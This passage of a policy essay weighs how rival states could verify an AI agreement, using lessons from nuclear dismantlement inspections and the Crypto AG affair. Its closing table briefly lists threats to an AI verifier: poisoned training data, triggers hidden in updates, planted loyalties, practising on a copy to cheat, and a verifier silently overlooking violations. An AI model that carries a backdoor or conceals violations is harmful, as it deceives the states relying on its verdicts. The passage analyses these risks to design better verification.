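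From 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, tried to apply this idea to plutonium from dismantled weapons. In this Trilateral Initiative, a detector behind an information barrier would check, for example, whether plutonium was present and whether its mass exceeded an agreed threshold. The partners made good technical progress, but the project ended in 2002 and the two governments never put the inspections into effect.

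Britain and Norway then worked on the problem together, and the London research group VERTIC took part in the early stages (Norway and the United Kingdom, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative*, 2010). NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research foundation, describes a joint project from 2007 to build an information barrier that was robust, simple and relatively inexpensive. In joint exercises in 2008 and 2009, Norway played a nuclear state called "Torland", and the British played inspectors from "Luvania" who monitored the dismantling of a mock weapon. The two countries swapped roles in 2010.

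The 2010 negotiations are an example of a workable bargain. According to the UK government (2012), the inspectors asked for detailed information, access and equipment on site. For security reasons, the hosts insisted on supplying and operating the equipment, but they agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection. The inspectors did not have to trust the host's equipment, because the host could not know which unit they would examine.

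Such arrangements can cause friction even between partners who want them to succeed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes an account in which the host team expected an equal say in authenticating the equipment, because a mistake could make it look like a violator. The monitoring team found the host's requests for explanations "intrusive and controlling". When the monitoring team refused them, the host team doubted its sincerity.

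Engineers from both sides can approve a radiation detector because it is simple enough to understand. The parties to an AI agreement could not approve the verifier in the same way, because a large AI model is too complex. They could, however, jointly build a simple barrier between the verifier and the outside world that limits its output to a verdict.

### Self-reliance or a neutral host

One response is that rivals should accept only what they build or check themselves. Crypto AG's history is good support for this view. The Soviet Union and China escaped the operation by building their own machines, and Switzerland escaped it by checking what it bought. A government that follows this rule does not have to judge a supplier's character or guess who owns it.

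Taken strictly, the rule would also prevent an AI model from delivering a binding verdict, since neither side can fully check one. The model could still search the records and point to specific evidence for inspectors from both sides to judge, which would greatly reduce the danger of a false accusation. But it could still pass over a violation without reporting it, so each side would want its own model to search the same records, which the inspected state might not allow.

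The opposing view is that a neutral host is still useful as long as nobody relies on its honesty. It can offer a site that neither rival can easily seize, guard the building and keep the equipment running while the two governments quarrel. Both governments can attach their own seals and sensors and hold keys that the system needs to start. To test such a plan, its designers can assume that one rival secretly owns the host and ask what that rival could do. The plan still relies on the host's honesty if the rival could read the records or change a verdict undetected. If it could only cut the power or delay a report, the other side would notice and could leave.

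This second view is convincing for the site and the hardware, where seals, random inspections and joint keys can replace most of the trust that customers placed in Crypto AG because it was Swiss. But a neutral host cannot make up for a model that nobody can check.

### States too weak to check

Both views assume that a government has its own experts. Most of Crypto AG's customers had few, as would most members of a large AI agreement. They could follow the judgement of a stronger state, but that state might have its own interests. For example, a country that relied on Britain's reports about Huawei would be trusting GCHQ, which had known about the Crypto AG operation and benefited from it.

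Listening to several strong states that distrust each other is safer, but it has the same limit as shared control. If Washington and Beijing both approve a verifier, a third country can infer that it probably doesn't favour either of them, but not that it is fair to third countries.

Weak states could also pool their experts. In December 2011, the UK-Norway Initiative (2012) showed its methods to officials from twelve countries without nuclear weapons at a workshop, where they could comment on the research. Norway, which also had no nuclear weapons, helped design the equipment. A group of smaller states could do something similar with an AI verifier and ask for a veto over its updates.

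Governments could sometimes avoid the complicated technology altogether. Crypto Museum reports that in 1969 only Argentina was using a machine the Americans could not attack, and thinks it may have been one that used one-time tape. A government that made its own tape did not need to trust anyone's algorithm. In an AI agreement, the equivalent would be seals, power meters and counts of chips, which a small country's technicians can understand. These would reveal a hidden data centre more easily than a forbidden use of a declared one, so a weak state that refused to depend on an AI verifier would have to accept less thorough inspections.

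| Check | Crypto AG | Counterpart for an AI verifier | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of owners | The police could not identify them in 1995 | Name the owners and the suppliers of data, chips and staff | Outsiders can poison the training data |
| Published algorithms | Many customers had secret variants | Publish the weights, data and instructions | A cheater can practise on a copy |
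| The buyer's own experts | They found flaws in Yugoslavia and Switzerland | Joint teams examine the model | Nobody can fully examine a large model |
| Units picked at random | They would have revealed different versions | Take apart randomly chosen chips and sensors | A flaw in every copy looks normal |
| Control of updates | Most repairs left machines readable | Both sides sign each new version | A fair-looking update may contain a trigger |
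| Several suppliers | Western services influenced 16 of 18 named firms | Compare models from rival suppliers | The models may share training data |
| Protection for insiders | Frutiger's report led nowhere | Staff can report to all the parties | Staff may not know about a planted loyalty |
| Oversight by the host state | The Swiss service joined in | The parties send their own inspectors | The host may secretly help one side |
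| Shared control | Two allies deceived the same customers | Rivals hold joint keys and vetoes | Rivals may cooperate against third countries |
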